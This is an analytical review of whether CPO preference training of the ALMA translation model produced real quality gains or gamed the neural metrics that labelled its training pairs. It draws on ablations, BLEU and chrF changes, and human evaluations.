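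Training a model to reject a human reference also makes it less likely to use human wording. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* rebuilt the CPO pairs with xCOMET as the only labelling metric and measured their overlap with the references using chrF, which gives a text identical to its reference a score of 100. The chosen texts averaged 75.95 and the rejected ones 78.48. Translations by ALMA and GPT-4 scored around 60, so the averages imply that the human reference was rejected in roughly half the pairs and chosen in about two-fifths. Overall, the contrast pushed the model slightly away from human wording.

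The same study built pairs from ALMA's translations alone, with almost the same average xCOMET scores for the chosen and rejected texts as before. This time the chosen texts overlapped slightly more with the references than the rejected ones, at 57.18 against 55.69. Because the metric was the same in both cases, the shift away from human wording came from the mix of candidates as well as from the metric.

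A model can move away from human wording without any metric being involved, and this isn't necessarily a fault. When Xu, Murray and colleagues trained with CPO on pairs that no metric had labelled, BLEU fell by 5.6 points for translation into English and by less for translation out of it, though they judged many of the reworded translations accurate. A contrastive loss can change a model's style by itself, so a drop in word overlap after CPO is weak evidence that the metric's bias has passed into the model.

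CPO also has no frozen reference model to limit how far the model drifts from its starting point. Its imitation term keeps training stable, but it does so by pulling the model towards the chosen translations, which are the ones the metric scored highest. If those translations share a bias, the model learns that bias too.

The missing reference model may matter less than it seems. DPO has one, yet in Xu, Murray and colleagues' tests it damaged the model far more than CPO did. The original CPO run was also short and trained few parameters, which left less room for any habit, good or bad, to develop. Longer training on the same pairs would weaken this protection.

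### Is training safer than choosing at output?

The number of candidates is one reason to agree with Pombal and colleagues that indirect interference distorts evaluation less. CPO used three candidates per source, while Pombal and colleagues used 20 in their main MBR experiments. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the metric's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The metric then overrates the highest-scoring candidate by an average of 0.8 points with three candidates, 1.9 with 20, and 2.8 with 256.

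A stronger reason is that CPO doesn't use the metric at output time. In reranking, the metric picks the translation that is then evaluated, so the score includes every error that helped that translation get picked, even random ones. In MBR decoding, the metric compares candidates with each other, while the later evaluation compares the chosen one with a human reference. But the same network computes both scores and is likely to repeat many of its errors. In CPO, the metric picks among translations of the training sentences, and the developer then evaluates the model on new sentences. There is no reason to expect a chance error in scoring a training sentence to recur on a new one. Only a consistent bias can carry over, and only if the model has learned to produce the kind of translation it favours.

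A learned habit has its own dangers, though, because training changes what the model produces, while MBR decoding can only choose from what it already produces. A developer can switch off MBR decoding and get the ordinary output back, but can't as easily remove a habit from the weights. A developer can also use MBR decoding on a model trained with CPO, which combines the two effects.

A metric can also influence translations as much through training as through decoding. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) had an English-to-German model produce 256 candidates per sentence and used a metric to pick one. They compared outputting the chosen candidates directly with fine-tuning the same model on them and letting it translate normally. The fine-tuning was supervised and used no rejected examples, so it resembles only the imitation half of CPO. The table shows each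 method's gain over the original model on the 2020 version of COMET, which was not used to pick the candidates.

| Metric that picked the winners | Output directly | Fine-tuned on about 30,000 sentences | Fine-tuned on 200,000 web sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (reranking) | +1.42 | +1.84 | +2.70 |
| BLEURT (MBR decoding) | +1.56 | +0.23 | +2.15 |

With the larger data set, training on the winners raised the score on both metrics more than outputting them directly did, so training does not always have a weaker effect than decoding.

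The researchers took a model already fine-tuned on human translations and trained it further on its own outputs, selected with MetricX. Professional translators then gave it an average MQM penalty of 1.099, down from 1.183, so at least part of the benefit was real. But the experiment doesn't show how much bias the model picked up along with the improvement. Finkelstein and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model may overfit the metric used to select its training data, so they relied on COMET instead. They also note that COMET and BLEURT were trained on the same human judgements, so COMET may overrate the models trained on translations selected with BLEURT.

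The argument that CPO is safer than MBR decoding is therefore strong for random errors but much weaker for consistent ones. Using few candidates and a short training run should keep a bias small, but doesn't remove it.

### What data filtering shows

Pombal and colleagues measured indirect interference in their experiment on data filtering, a simpler method than CPO. They fine-tuned one copy of a small model, Gemma-2B, on a random sample and three more on the examples that CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX respectively rated best. The table gives the four models' WMT'23 results on the same three reference-free metrics for two of the four translation directions tested. Lower MetricX scores are better.

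| Training data | CometKiwi, en→zh | xCOMET, en→zh | MetricX, en→zh | CometKiwi, de→en | xCOMET, de→en | MetricX, de→en |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 73.66 | 80.22 | 5.94 |
| Picked by CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 75.08 | 83.24 | 5.77 |
| Picked by xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 72.44 | 79.51 | 7.71 |
| Picked by MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 73.19 | 78.63 | 7.34 |

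From English into Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection got the best score on that metric. Its advantage over the other filtered models was small compared with the overall gain from filtering. On CometKiwi, for example, the CometKiwi-filtered model scored 5.20 points above the model trained on a random sample and 0.91 points above the MetricX-filtered model. Across nine metrics, including BLEU and chrF, the three filtered models beat the random-sample model in 25 of 27 comparisons.

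If the whole 0.91 were bias, CometKiwi would overstate its model's gain by about a fifth. But the two models may also differ in quality, and a bias that CometKiwi and MetricX share would raise both models' scores without affecting the difference between them. No human judges rated these models, so the true overstatement could be smaller or larger.

The other translation directions fit the self-preference pattern poorly. From German into English, the model trained on data selected with CometKiwi scored best on all three metrics, while the models trained on data selected with xCOMET and MetricX scored worse than the one trained on a random sample, even on the metric used to select their data. CometKiwi's selection also led to the best scores on all three metrics from English into German and from Chinese into English. Differences in how useful the selected data were can evidently outweigh any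 advantage from using the same metric for selection and evaluation.

The metrics selected very different examples. Going by the overlap that Pombal and colleagues report, MetricX's selection of 80,000 examples shared only about 4,800 with CometKiwi's and a few dozen with xCOMET's. Two random samples of that size would share about 640. The top examples for xCOMET and MetricX therefore overlapped less than chance would predict, although both metrics were trained largely on WMT ratings. When fewer than 1 in 100 examples are kept, the selection seems to depend heavily on each metric's peculiarities.

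CPO selects less severely than filtering, since it picks the best and worst of three translations instead of the top 0.8% of a huge pool. It also compares translations of the same source, so a metric's tendency to score some kinds of source text higher mostly cancels, whereas in filtering that tendency can determine which examples enter the training data. But CPO also trains the model against rejected translations, which can push it away from wording that the metric underrates. Filtering has no rejected translations, so a small effect there doesn't guarantee a small one in CPO.

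## What evidence did the authors give that the gains are real?

Xu and colleagues labelled their training pairs with the same metrics they used to report results, so they asked whether the new translations were better or "just metric-preferred". They made a reasonable case that the improvement was real. When they retrained the model with only one of the two labelling metrics, its scores rose on both, and also on BLEURT, a metric from outside the COMET family. Two other training methods used the same data and mostly failed to raise the scores, which suggests that training on translations selected with a metric isn't enough to raise them. Human raters also preferred the new model's translations to the old one's, which would be hard to explain if CPO had only taught the model a quirk of KIWI-XXL.

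Xu and colleagues' tests show that the gain was at least partly real in the one translation direction that people judged. But the tests cannot establish "the absence of bias in this approach", which is what the researchers concluded.

### Retraining with one metric at a time

Xu and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs with KIWI-XXL alone and then with xCOMET alone, instead of averaging the two metrics' scores, and reran CPO from the same starting model.

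| Metric that labelled the pairs | KIWI-XXL, en→xx | xCOMET, en→xx | KIWI-XXL, xx→en | xCOMET, xx→en |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA before CPO) | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| KIWI-XXL | 85.87 | 93.97 | 82.59 | 88.82 |
| xCOMET | 85.43 | 94.09 | 82.33 | 89.17 |
| Both, averaged | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

Most of the gain on KIWI-XXL remained when xCOMET labelled the training data instead. In translation out of English, the model trained on KIWI-XXL's labels gained 3.21 points on KIWI-XXL, and the model trained on xCOMET's labels gained 2.77, about 86% as much. This is good evidence that the model was not mainly exploiting faults peculiar to one metric.

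In all four comparisons, the model scored higher on a metric when that metric had labelled its preference pairs. The advantage ranged from 0.12 to 0.44 points, or 9 to 24% of the gain. Pombal and colleagues found an advantage of similar size when they filtered English-to-Chinese data. Xu and colleagues saw no significant bias in these numbers, and they may be right, since differences this small could change if they repeated the training.

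A larger problem is that the test can't detect errors that the two metrics share. Suppose a gain of 3 points consists of 1.5 points of real quality, 1 point of bias common to both metrics and 0.5 points of bias specific to the labelling metric. Switching the labelling metric would remove only the last 0.5, and the other 2.5 would look like real improvement. KIWI-XXL and xCOMET probably share some errors, because the same company, Unbabel, released both. They may also have picked the same winner and loser for many sources, in which case the two training sets were partly identical.

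### Does it matter that other methods failed?

Xu and colleagues also reasoned that if training on metric-chosen translations automatically raised the metric's score, any training method should raise it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen translations and DPO on the full pairs both slightly lowered KIWI-XXL scores for translation out of English. They took this as a sign that the scores are hard to game.

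The results for SFT were more mixed than the authors suggest. They write that SFT reduced performance on all three of their reference-free metrics, but the score from KIWI-22, the smaller CometKiwi model, rose from 82.48 to 82.57. For translation into English, SFT raised all three scores. Its gain on xCOMET was 1.66 points, 70% of CPO's 2.37.

Even if SFT and DPO had failed completely, this would reveal little about CPO, because they could fail in the same way whether CPO's gains are real or come from gaming the metric. They would have taught the model too little about quality in the first case and too little about the metric's quirks in the second. A method that barely changes what a model writes will neither improve its translations much nor exploit a metric much. Judging by BLEU, SFT and DPO did change ALMA's wording less than CPO did. For translation out of English, BLEU fell by about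 1 point with either of them and by 4.84 with CPO.

DPO's scores came much closer to CPO's when Xu and colleagues added the imitation term and kept the same pairs, so the original DPO loss must have been the obstacle. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues observed the problem in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024). When they trained another translation model, TowerInstruct-7B, with plain DPO, the chosen translations became less likely along with the rejected ones.

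Yet plain DPO did raise the metric scores in that experiment. Agrawal and colleagues had labelled their pairs with the average score from two sizes of xCOMET. For translation out of English, training raised the model's score on the smaller xCOMET model from 85.32 to 86.14 and lowered its MetricX penalty from 1.78 to 1.44. But chrF, which counts overlapping characters, fell from 52.25 to 49.90, and Agrawal and colleagues describe the output as lower in quality. No human judges rated this model, so it isn't a confirmed case of gaming. It does show that DPO can raise the scores, even though it failed to in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

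### The BLEURT check

KIWI-XXL, xCOMET and KIWI-22 all belong to the COMET family, so Xu and colleagues also tested the model with BLEURT, which compares each translation with a human reference. The average BLEURT score rose from 75.02 to 76.04 for translation out of English and from 73.96 to 74.79 for translation into English. Scores rose in all ten translation directions, with gains ranging from 0.21 points for Russian into English to 2.11 for Chinese into English.

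A one-point gain on BLEURT doesn't mean the same as a one-point gain on KIWI-XXL, so Xu and colleagues interpreted their gains using a conversion from *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024). Kocmi and colleagues took 6,530 pairs of translation systems that people had compared and calculated how often a metric's ranking matched the human one at different score gaps. When two systems differ by 1.07 points on BLEURT, for example, the rankings match about 80% of the time. The table applies these conversions, along with the one that Xu and colleagues give for KIWI-XXL, to the change from ALMA to the CPO model, ALMA-13B-R.

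| Metric | Change, en→xx | Expected agreement with people | Change, xx→en | Expected agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIWI-XXL (labelled the pairs) | +3.08 | 90–95% | +0.93 | 70–75% |
| xCOMET (labelled the pairs) | +1.29 | 80–85% | +2.37 | 90–95% |
| KIWI-22 | +0.86 | 90–95% | +0.80 | 85–90% |
| COMET-22 | +0.74 | 85–90% | +0.62 | 80–85% |
| BLEURT | +1.02 | 75–80% | +0.83 | 70–75% |
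| BLEU | −4.84 | over 85%, that ALMA was better | −0.37 | 50–55%, that ALMA was better |

If the labelling had greatly inflated the scores, both metrics used for it should stand out from the others, but in each direction only one is at or near the top. BLEURT gives the weakest support of the five neural metrics, though its gains are still large enough that people would usually agree with them. These percentages are rough because almost none of the systems behind the conversion were built on large language models. Kocmi and colleagues also warn that using the same metric for training and evaluation can inflate the results, so the percentages for KIWI-XXL and xCOMET may be too high.

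BLEURT is better evidence than a second COMET model would have been, but it isn't fully independent of COMET, since it was trained on many of the same human ratings.

### The fall in BLEU

Two metrics that use references gave conflicting results for the CPO model. Out of English, COMET-22 rose for every language, while BLEU fell for every language, by between 3.75 points (German) and 6.06 (Czech). Into English, the average fall in BLEU was small only because a rise of about 2.7 points for Icelandic partly offset falls for the other four languages. CPO also lowered the smaller, 7-billion-parameter ALMA's BLEU score out of English from 29.78 to 25.41, while raising its KIWI-XXL score from 80.80 to 83.34.

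Xu and colleagues argue, under the heading "Stop Using BLEU", that BLEU can misjudge strong systems. Their main example is the WMT winner for Czech into English, which scored 64.14 on BLEU, far above GPT-4's 46.86, but scored slightly below GPT-4 on KIWI-XXL. They suspect that the winner was trained on text very similar to the test set and so matched its wording.

On COMET-22, the WMT winners still beat the CPO model by 88.40 to 87.74 when translating from English and 85.60 to 85.21 when translating into English. The authors have a related explanation for this. They think the human references are often worse than the systems' translations, so a metric that relies on references can penalise a good translation for differing from a bad reference. They therefore recommend metrics that don't use references.

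Kocmi and colleagues partly support the case against BLEU. They found that a lead of 2 BLEU points matched human judgement only about 55% of the time when the two systems came from different teams, but about 90% of the time when one was an improved version of the other. ALMA-13B-R is an improved version of ALMA, so BLEU would normally be fairly reliable here. But CPO can change a model's wording far more than an ordinary improvement does. BLEU also fell when Xu, Murray and colleagues later applied CPO to pairs that no metric had labelled, so a fall in BLEU is not a clear sign of gaming.

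The argument from flawed references is partly circular. Xu and colleagues' main evidence against the references is that KIWI-XXL and xCOMET scored many of them lower than machine translations. If these two metrics underrate the way human translators write, the references would look poor, a model that moved away from their wording would look better, and a metric that compared the model's output with the references would seem unreliable. Bad references would produce the same results. Somebody has to read the translations to find out which explanation is right, because more scores from the same two metrics can't settle it.

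Xu, Murray and colleagues later stopped using metrics to label pairs because they wanted to avoid bias in the evaluation. The precaution was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the lead author's earlier conclusion that there was no bias.

### The human evaluation

The best evidence that the gains are real is a human evaluation in which four bilingual raters scored English translations of 400 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6. Xu and colleagues report an average of 4.86 for the original ALMA and 5.16 for ALMA-13B-R. The increase of 0.30 is about a quarter of the gap between ALMA's average and a perfect score.

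They also report "win ratios" of 62.5% for ALMA and 77.8% for ALMA-13B-R. These add up to 140.3%, so the ratios must count a tie as a win for both models. That puts ties at 40.3% of the sentences. Subtracting them leaves strict wins:

- ALMA-13B-R better: 77.8 − 40.3 = 37.5%, or 150 sentences
- ALMA better: 62.5 − 40.3 = 22.2%, or about 89 sentences
- Tied: 40.3%, or about 161 sentences

The reported average ranks, 1.40 and 1.60, are consistent with this interpretation, because counting each tied translation as rank 1.5 would give averages of about 1.42 and 1.58.

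When the raters saw a difference, they favoured ALMA-13B-R about 63% of the time. If the two models were equally good and the raters' choices were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 10,000 trials. So CPO very probably improved translation from Chinese into English, though for most sentences the raters either saw no difference or preferred the old model.

This result also supports Xu and colleagues' doubts about BLEU, at least for Chinese-to-English translation. BLEU fell from 25.46 to 23.23 on the full test set, yet people preferred the new translations.

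However, the raters judged only one of the ten directions, and it was a favourable one, with the largest BLEURT gain of all ten. Among directions into English, it also had the largest KIWI-XXL gain, at 2.76 points, while the others each gained less than 0.8. Gaming is a greater concern in translation from English, where KIWI-XXL rose most and BLEU fell most. From English into Chinese, for example, KIWI-XXL rose by 4.36 points while BLEU fell by 5.78. The raters did not judge that direction, so the human evaluation can't show whether readers of Chinese would have noticed an improvement.

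Each translation also received only one rating, so there is no way to measure how much the raters agreed. Random disagreement between them largely averages out over 400 sentences, but a shared preference, such as one for smoother English, does not.

The test also doesn't show whether quality improved as much as the metrics imply. A gain can be partly real and partly the result of gaming. The human score rose by 0.30 and the KIWI-XXL score by 2.76, but without a conversion between the two scales, nobody can say whether the KIWI-XXL gain is exaggerated.

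Finally, the raters compared the CPO model only with the original ALMA, so their ratings don't test Xu and colleagues' claim that it also matched or beat GPT-4 and the WMT winners. In a small outside test that included GPT-4, Agrawal and colleagues asked one linguist per language pair to score five systems' translations of 200 WMT'23 source texts from 0 to 100. From Chinese into English, Google Translate averaged 79.85, GPT-4 79.12 and ALMA-13B-R 66.02, the lowest of the five. GPT-4's translation was the best or tied for best on 108 of the 200 texts, and ALMA-13B-R's on 51. The linguist marked up to a quarter of the Chinese source texts as problematic, so the test may partly have measured how well the systems handle messy input. Even so, GPT-4 led ALMA-13B-R by about 13 points, whereas the two had nearly tied on KIWI-XXL and xCOMET on the earlier Chinese-to-English test set.

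From English into German, the linguist's scores were much closer, with GPT-4 at 87.98 and ALMA-13B-R fourth at 84.96. The differences between systems were not statistically significant. On the same translations, a smaller version of the xCOMET model that had labelled ALMA-13B-R's training pairs ranked ALMA-13B-R second, ahead of GPT-4. This result is consistent with gaming the metric, but one linguist's scores for 200 texts are not enough to establish it.

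## What happened when others varied the metric and the candidates?

Xu and colleagues switched only between two closely related labelling metrics, so their checks couldn't show how much CPO's results depend on the metric, the candidates or the loss. The most direct published test is *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues presented at WMT in 2024. Two of them, Ricardo Rei and Nuno Guerreiro, had led the work on COMET and xCOMET.

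They started from the same 13-billion-parameter ALMA and used the original code, training settings and source sentences, with the same human, GPT-4 and ALMA candidates. They labelled the pairs separately with xCOMET, KIWI-XXL and chrF. They then trained ALMA on each set of pairs twice, once with CPO and once with SFT on the chosen translations alone. Comparing the two shows what the rejected translations add.

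When chrF is the labelling metric, the human reference always gets the top score, so it becomes the chosen translation. The rejected one is whichever of the two machine translations overlaps less with the reference.

### Neural scores rose and word overlap fell

The table shows the results for translation out of English on the WMT'22 test set. This version of MetricX uses references and was not used for the labelling. Lower MetricX scores are better. ALMA's starting scores differ from those in the original CPO paper, so the figures in the table are comparable only with each other.

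| Training | xCOMET | KIWI-XXL | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA) | 91.91 | 81.17 | 1.83 | 49.49 | 28.28 |
| SFT, xCOMET labels | 92.38 | 81.67 | 1.77 | 50.28 | 28.91 |
| CPO, xCOMET labels | 92.75 | 83.60 | 1.64 | 47.69 | 25.63 |
| SFT, KIWI-XXL labels | 92.44 | 81.93 | 1.77 | 50.49 | 29.03 |
| CPO, KIWI-XXL labels | 92.19 | 83.64 | 1.71 | 48.11 | 25.35 |
| SFT, chrF labels | 92.20 | 81.70 | 1.77 | 50.30 | 28.91 |
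| CPO, chrF labels | 88.89 | 80.99 | 1.84 | 42.50 | 19.33 |

With xCOMET labels, CPO improved all three neural metrics and lowered both lexical ones. SFT on the same chosen translations improved all five, but improved the neural metrics less than CPO did. So imitating the chosen translations brought ALMA's wording slightly closer to the human references, and adding the rejected translations to the training moved it away.

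CPO raised the KIWI-XXL score by 2.43 points with xCOMET's labels and by 2.47 with KIWI-XXL's. Because the gain was almost as large without KIWI-XXL's labels, a quirk of that metric can't explain it. The choice of labelling metric mattered a lot for the xCOMET score, though. CPO raised it by 0.84 points with xCOMET's labels but only 0.28 with KIWI-XXL's, less than the 0.53 that SFT gained with the same KIWI-XXL labels. Xu and colleagues had found a much smaller difference in their version of this test.

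On the WMT'23 test set, neural metrics again improved while lexical metrics fell, and the changes were larger. CPO with xCOMET labels raised xCOMET from 86.19 to 88.09 and KIWI-XXL from 73.08 to 76.75, and improved MetricX from 2.42 to 2.09. It lowered chrF from 47.31 to 44.29 and BLEU from 29.43 to 25.15.

For translation into English, the results were nearly consistent across metrics. On WMT'22, CPO with xCOMET labels raised xCOMET from 87.80 to 89.95, KIWI-XXL from 80.86 to 81.89, chrF from 58.53 to 59.83 and BLEU from 31.78 to 32.41. MetricX improved from 2.42 to 2.27. chrF rose for all five source languages, and BLEU fell only for Chinese. Training on a neural metric's preferences therefore doesn't always reduce overlap with human translations.

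### Czech is the most suspicious case

For translation out of English, results differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. This table gives the change in scores from the original ALMA after CPO with xCOMET labels. For MetricX, a negative change is an improvement.

| Target language | xCOMET | KIWI-XXL | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | +0.06 | +2.62 | −0.08 | −3.00 | −3.98 |
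| German | +1.02 | +2.51 | −0.10 | −1.00 | −1.45 |
| Icelandic | +0.13 | +2.02 | −0.32 | −1.61 | −2.20 |
| Russian | +1.75 | +2.89 | −0.33 | −1.33 | −1.89 |
| Chinese | +0.89 | +1.90 | −0.17 | −1.95 | −3.49 |

KIWI-XXL rose by roughly two to three points everywhere. xCOMET scores hardly changed for Czech and Icelandic, even though xCOMET was used to label the pairs. For Czech, SFT on the same chosen translations raised xCOMET by 0.69, far more than CPO did.

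The Czech results look worse for CPO when KIWI-XXL supplied the labels. CPO raised the KIWI-XXL score from 81.96 to 84.81, while SFT reached 83.01. But SFT did better on every other metric, with 91.57 on xCOMET against 90.21 for CPO, 1.40 on MetricX (where lower is better) against 1.43, 55.29 on chrF against 51.23, and 28.69 on BLEU against 23.53. CPO's xCOMET score was also below ALMA's original 90.80.

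Metric gaming should produce an advantage that appears only on the labelling metric. The evidence for it is weaker on WMT'23, where the CPO model again scored worse than both SFT and the original ALMA on xCOMET, but slightly better than SFT on MetricX (1.73 against 1.77, where lower is better). The MetricX difference is tiny in both tests, so the evidence for gaming comes mainly from xCOMET, and no Czech reader has compared the two models' translations.

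### Leaving out one source of candidates

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suspected that the drop in word overlap came from the mix of candidates, so they removed the human, GPT-4 and ALMA translations in turn. They kept xCOMET as the labelling metric. Here are the results of CPO out of English on WMT'22:

| Candidates | xCOMET | KIWI-XXL | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, GPT-4 and ALMA | 92.75 | 83.60 | 1.64 | 47.69 | 25.63 |
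| Human and GPT-4 | 92.74 | 83.13 | 1.65 | 48.54 | 27.17 |
| Human and ALMA | 92.22 | 83.16 | 1.67 | 46.82 | 24.53 |
| GPT-4 and ALMA | 92.44 | 81.97 | 1.78 | 50.67 | 28.55 |

Without the human references, chrF rose above its starting value of 49.49, and BLEU was slightly above its starting value. But the KIWI-XXL gain shrank by about two-thirds, the MetricX gain by roughly three-quarters, and the xCOMET gain by a third. The result was only a little better than SFT on the neural metrics.

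The smaller number of candidates can't explain the effect of removing the human references, because removing GPT-4's or ALMA's translations also left two candidates per source but kept most of the KIWI-XXL gain. The human references brought both the higher neural scores and the lower overlap. The contrast with human text may have taught ALMA something useful that chrF can't measure, or a style that all three neural metrics overrate.

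In translation into English, the human references contributed almost nothing. Removing them lowered xCOMET only from 89.95 to 89.91 and raised chrF from 59.83 to 60.59. Removing GPT-4's translations mattered more, lowering xCOMET to 88.81 and chrF to 57.91, below the original ALMA's chrF of 58.53.

### Training towards human translations backfired

One might blame the lost overlap on the pairs in which the human reference was rejected, but another experiment points the other way. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built three more sets of pairs in which the chosen translation always came from the same source. They still used xCOMET to make sure that the chosen translation scored higher than the rejected one, and discarded any sentence where this was impossible. These are the CPO results out of English:

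| Source of every chosen translation | xCOMET | KIWI-XXL | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 91.75 | 81.06 | 1.85 | 48.56 | 27.60 |
| GPT-4 | 90.50 | 78.81 | 2.02 | 50.22 | 27.00 |
| Human | 86.97 | 80.01 | 1.79 | 39.81 | 17.62 |

When the chosen translation always came from ALMA, or always from GPT-4, human references could appear only as rejected translations. Yet chrF fell by just 0.93 points in one case and rose by 0.73 in the other. When ALMA was trained always to prefer the human reference, its output became much less like human translations, with chrF falling by 9.68 points and BLEU by 10.66.

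CPO with chrF labels also always chooses the human reference. It lowered chrF by about seven points out of English and by 13 into English, from 58.53 to 45.32. This can't be gaming, because the metric used to pick the winners went down. SFT on the always-human set raised chrF from 49.49 to 50.12 out of English and improved the other four metrics, so the human references were not bad training data.

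The loss may explain this. Suppose ALMA gives a human translation a log-probability of −40 and its own translation −15. With β at 0.1, the preference loss is 2.58. CPO can cut this to 0.47 by lowering the log-probability of ALMA's own translation to −45, without making the human one any more likely. Both translations are then very improbable, so ALMA writes something else. The imitation term does make the human translation more likely, but training passes over each example only once. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not track these probabilities, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

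This explanation would fit the difference between directions. KIWI-XXL gave the human references the highest scores of the three candidates for translation out of English and the lowest for translation into English. The references were therefore probably chosen more often out of English, where overlap fell. Other differences between the directions, such as ALMA being better at English, may also have contributed.

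In the fixed-source experiment, CPO lowered the average xCOMET score for translation out of English in all three cases, even though xCOMET had scored the chosen translation higher in every pair. When one source supplies every chosen translation, ALMA can lower the loss by learning that source's style instead of quality. In the ordinary recipe, each source supplies some chosen and some rejected translations, so differences in style partly cancel out.

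### Sampling every candidate from ALMA

If differences between the sources cause the trouble, taking both translations in each pair from one model should reduce it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 translations of each source sentence from ALMA and ranked them by xCOMET. They then found the position in this ranking of ALMA's ordinary translation, made by taking the most probable token at each step. They took the chosen translation from a fixed number of places above that position and the rejected one from a fixed number below. Changing those two numbers let them control how good each translation was.

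They began by matching the average xCOMET scores of the original pairs, which were about 97 for chosen translations and 88 for rejected ones. They then looked for the best gap between chosen and rejected scores by trying nine combinations, pairing chosen translations that averaged 93.6, 95.8 or 98.2 with rejected ones that averaged 75.4, 84.5 or 92.2. ALMA's ordinary translations averaged 93.1.

The best combination paired the highest-scoring chosen translations with the middle group of rejected ones, which scored about 10% below ALMA's usual output. CPO worked less well when the chosen translation was barely better than ALMA's usual output, when the rejected one was very good or very bad, or when the gap between them was too wide. With the widest gap, where chosen translations scored 98.2 and rejected ones 75.4, the trained model scored 90.9 on xCOMET across all ten directions, compared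 with about 91.3 for the best combination.

This refines Xu and colleagues' advice to use high-quality rejected translations, since near-perfect ones aren't ideal either. A moderately flawed translation is still one ALMA might produce, and it differs enough from the chosen one for the metric's ranking to be meaningful.

| CPO with xCOMET labels, out of English | xCOMET | KIWI-XXL | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
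|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three sources | 92.75 | 83.60 | 1.64 | 47.69 | 25.63 |
| ALMA only, matched scores | 92.69 | 82.91 | 1.69 | 49.02 | 27.74 |
| ALMA only, best gap | 92.87 | 83.47 | 1.66 | 49.11 | 27.57 |

With the best gap, ALMA's own translations gave 95% of the original KIWI-XXL gain and a slightly higher xCOMET score, while chrF fell by 0.38 points instead of 1.80. The same model scored 89.58 on xCOMET when translating into English, slightly below the 89.95 from the original candidates, and raised chrF by 1.12. A developer can therefore get most of CPO's gains on neural metrics without paying for human or GPT-4 translations.

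xCOMET had three roles in this result, however. It labelled the pairs, identified the best of the nine combinations and supplied one of the final scores, and the choice among the nine used the same WMT'22 test set. WMT'23 is a fairer test because it played no part in that choice. The model with the best gap still did slightly better there than the one trained on three sources, at 88.50 to 88.09 on xCOMET and 76.87 to 76.75 on KIWI-XXL. Its chrF score was 46.48, against 44.29 for the three-source model and 47.31 for the original ALMA.

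The smaller loss of overlap doesn't rule out gaming. Two samples from ALMA can share the same number of words with the human reference and still differ in something that xCOMET overrates. Ranking 50 samples also creates more opportunities for such a difference to affect the choice than comparing three candidates does.

### Later work with other models and losses

CPO also lowered BLEU when Xu, Murray and colleagues used pairs that no metric had labelled, which suggests that the loss, rather than labelling by a metric, causes much of the shift in wording. Other contrastive methods had a similar effect. BLEU for translation out of English started at 26.5 and fell to 22.2 with CPO, 23.5 with DPO plus an imitation term, 23.3 with SimPO plus an imitation term, and 22.1 with KTO, which treats each translation as good or bad on its own instead of comparing it with a partner. But BLEU was 26.4 when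 KTO included an imitation term, and ARPO raised it. All the methods used the same pairs, so these differences must come from the training method.

Their preferred translations were again human references, but mixed with GPT-4o's revisions. CPO lowered the score on a smaller version of xCOMET only from 80.3 to 79.9, whereas the always-human pairs had lowered the score on the larger version by about five points. The drop may have been smaller because the model had already trained on the same human translations, which would have made them closer to its own output. The revisions, which stay close to the model's own draft, may also have limited the drop.

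Agrawal and colleagues trained models on pairs of machine translations, again labelled with xCOMET, and their CPO results show no loss of lexical overlap. The lower-scoring of their two CPO models averaged 52.95 on chrF for translation from English into German, Chinese and Russian, compared with 52.25 for the original TowerInstruct-7B. The CPO model also did better on the smaller xCOMET (86.43 against 85.32) and on MetricX (1.59 against 1.78). CPO can evidently raise neural and lexical scores together, at least with different candidates and a different starting model.

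Some evidence also supports sampling the candidates from the model being trained. Cui and colleagues worried that COMET metrics would favour training pairs selected with a metric from the same family, so they also evaluated their models with BLEURT. Both the smaller ALMA and NLLB-1.3B, a conventional translation model from Meta, scored higher on BLEURT when trained on pairs sampled this way than on the original three-source pairs. But Cui and colleagues also changed the loss and how they chose rejected translations, so the source of the candidates was not the only difference.

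### Gaming, harmless rewording or an unstable loss?

The experiments with fixed sources make gaming of the neural metric a poor explanation for the fall in chrF when CPO raises that metric. CPO lost far more overlap when it always favoured human text, and very little when ALMA supplied both sides of each pair. An unstable loss that reacts strongly to consistent differences between sources explains both results better.

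Instability doesn't explain why the neural scores rose, though. The gain could be a real improvement or a bias that the metrics share, and the loss of overlap is little help in deciding which. The model trained on its own translations kept nearly the whole neural gain and lost about a fifth as much chrF, so most of the lost overlap wasn't necessary for the higher scores.

The MetricX results partly support Xu and colleagues' case against BLEU. MetricX compares each translation with the human reference, and its scores still improved when CPO moved ALMA's translations away from the reference's wording. Google built MetricX independently of xCOMET and KIWI-XXL, the two metrics used for labelling, so its agreement with them is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other.

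An improvement on MetricX is weaker reassurance about CPO than it first appears, because MetricX also improved slightly for the model trained always to favour human text, from 1.83 to 1.79, while the other four metrics fell. In German, that model matched the ordinary CPO model's MetricX score of 1.12, even though its BLEU was 18.46 and the ordinary model's was 26.20. On WMT'23 translations out of English, BLEU fell from 29.43 to 15.54 and xCOMET fell from 86.19 to 81.01, but MetricX improved from 2.42 to 2.33 and KIWI-XXL rose from 73.08 to 73.55. Either xCOMET overstated the damage or the other two neural metrics failed to detect it.

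Harmless rewording and real damage can also occur in the same model. Xu, Murray and colleagues thought that a few errors were mixed in with CPO's many accurate rewordings. Gains on other sentences could offset these errors in an average score. Finding them would require reading the translations whose wording changed most.

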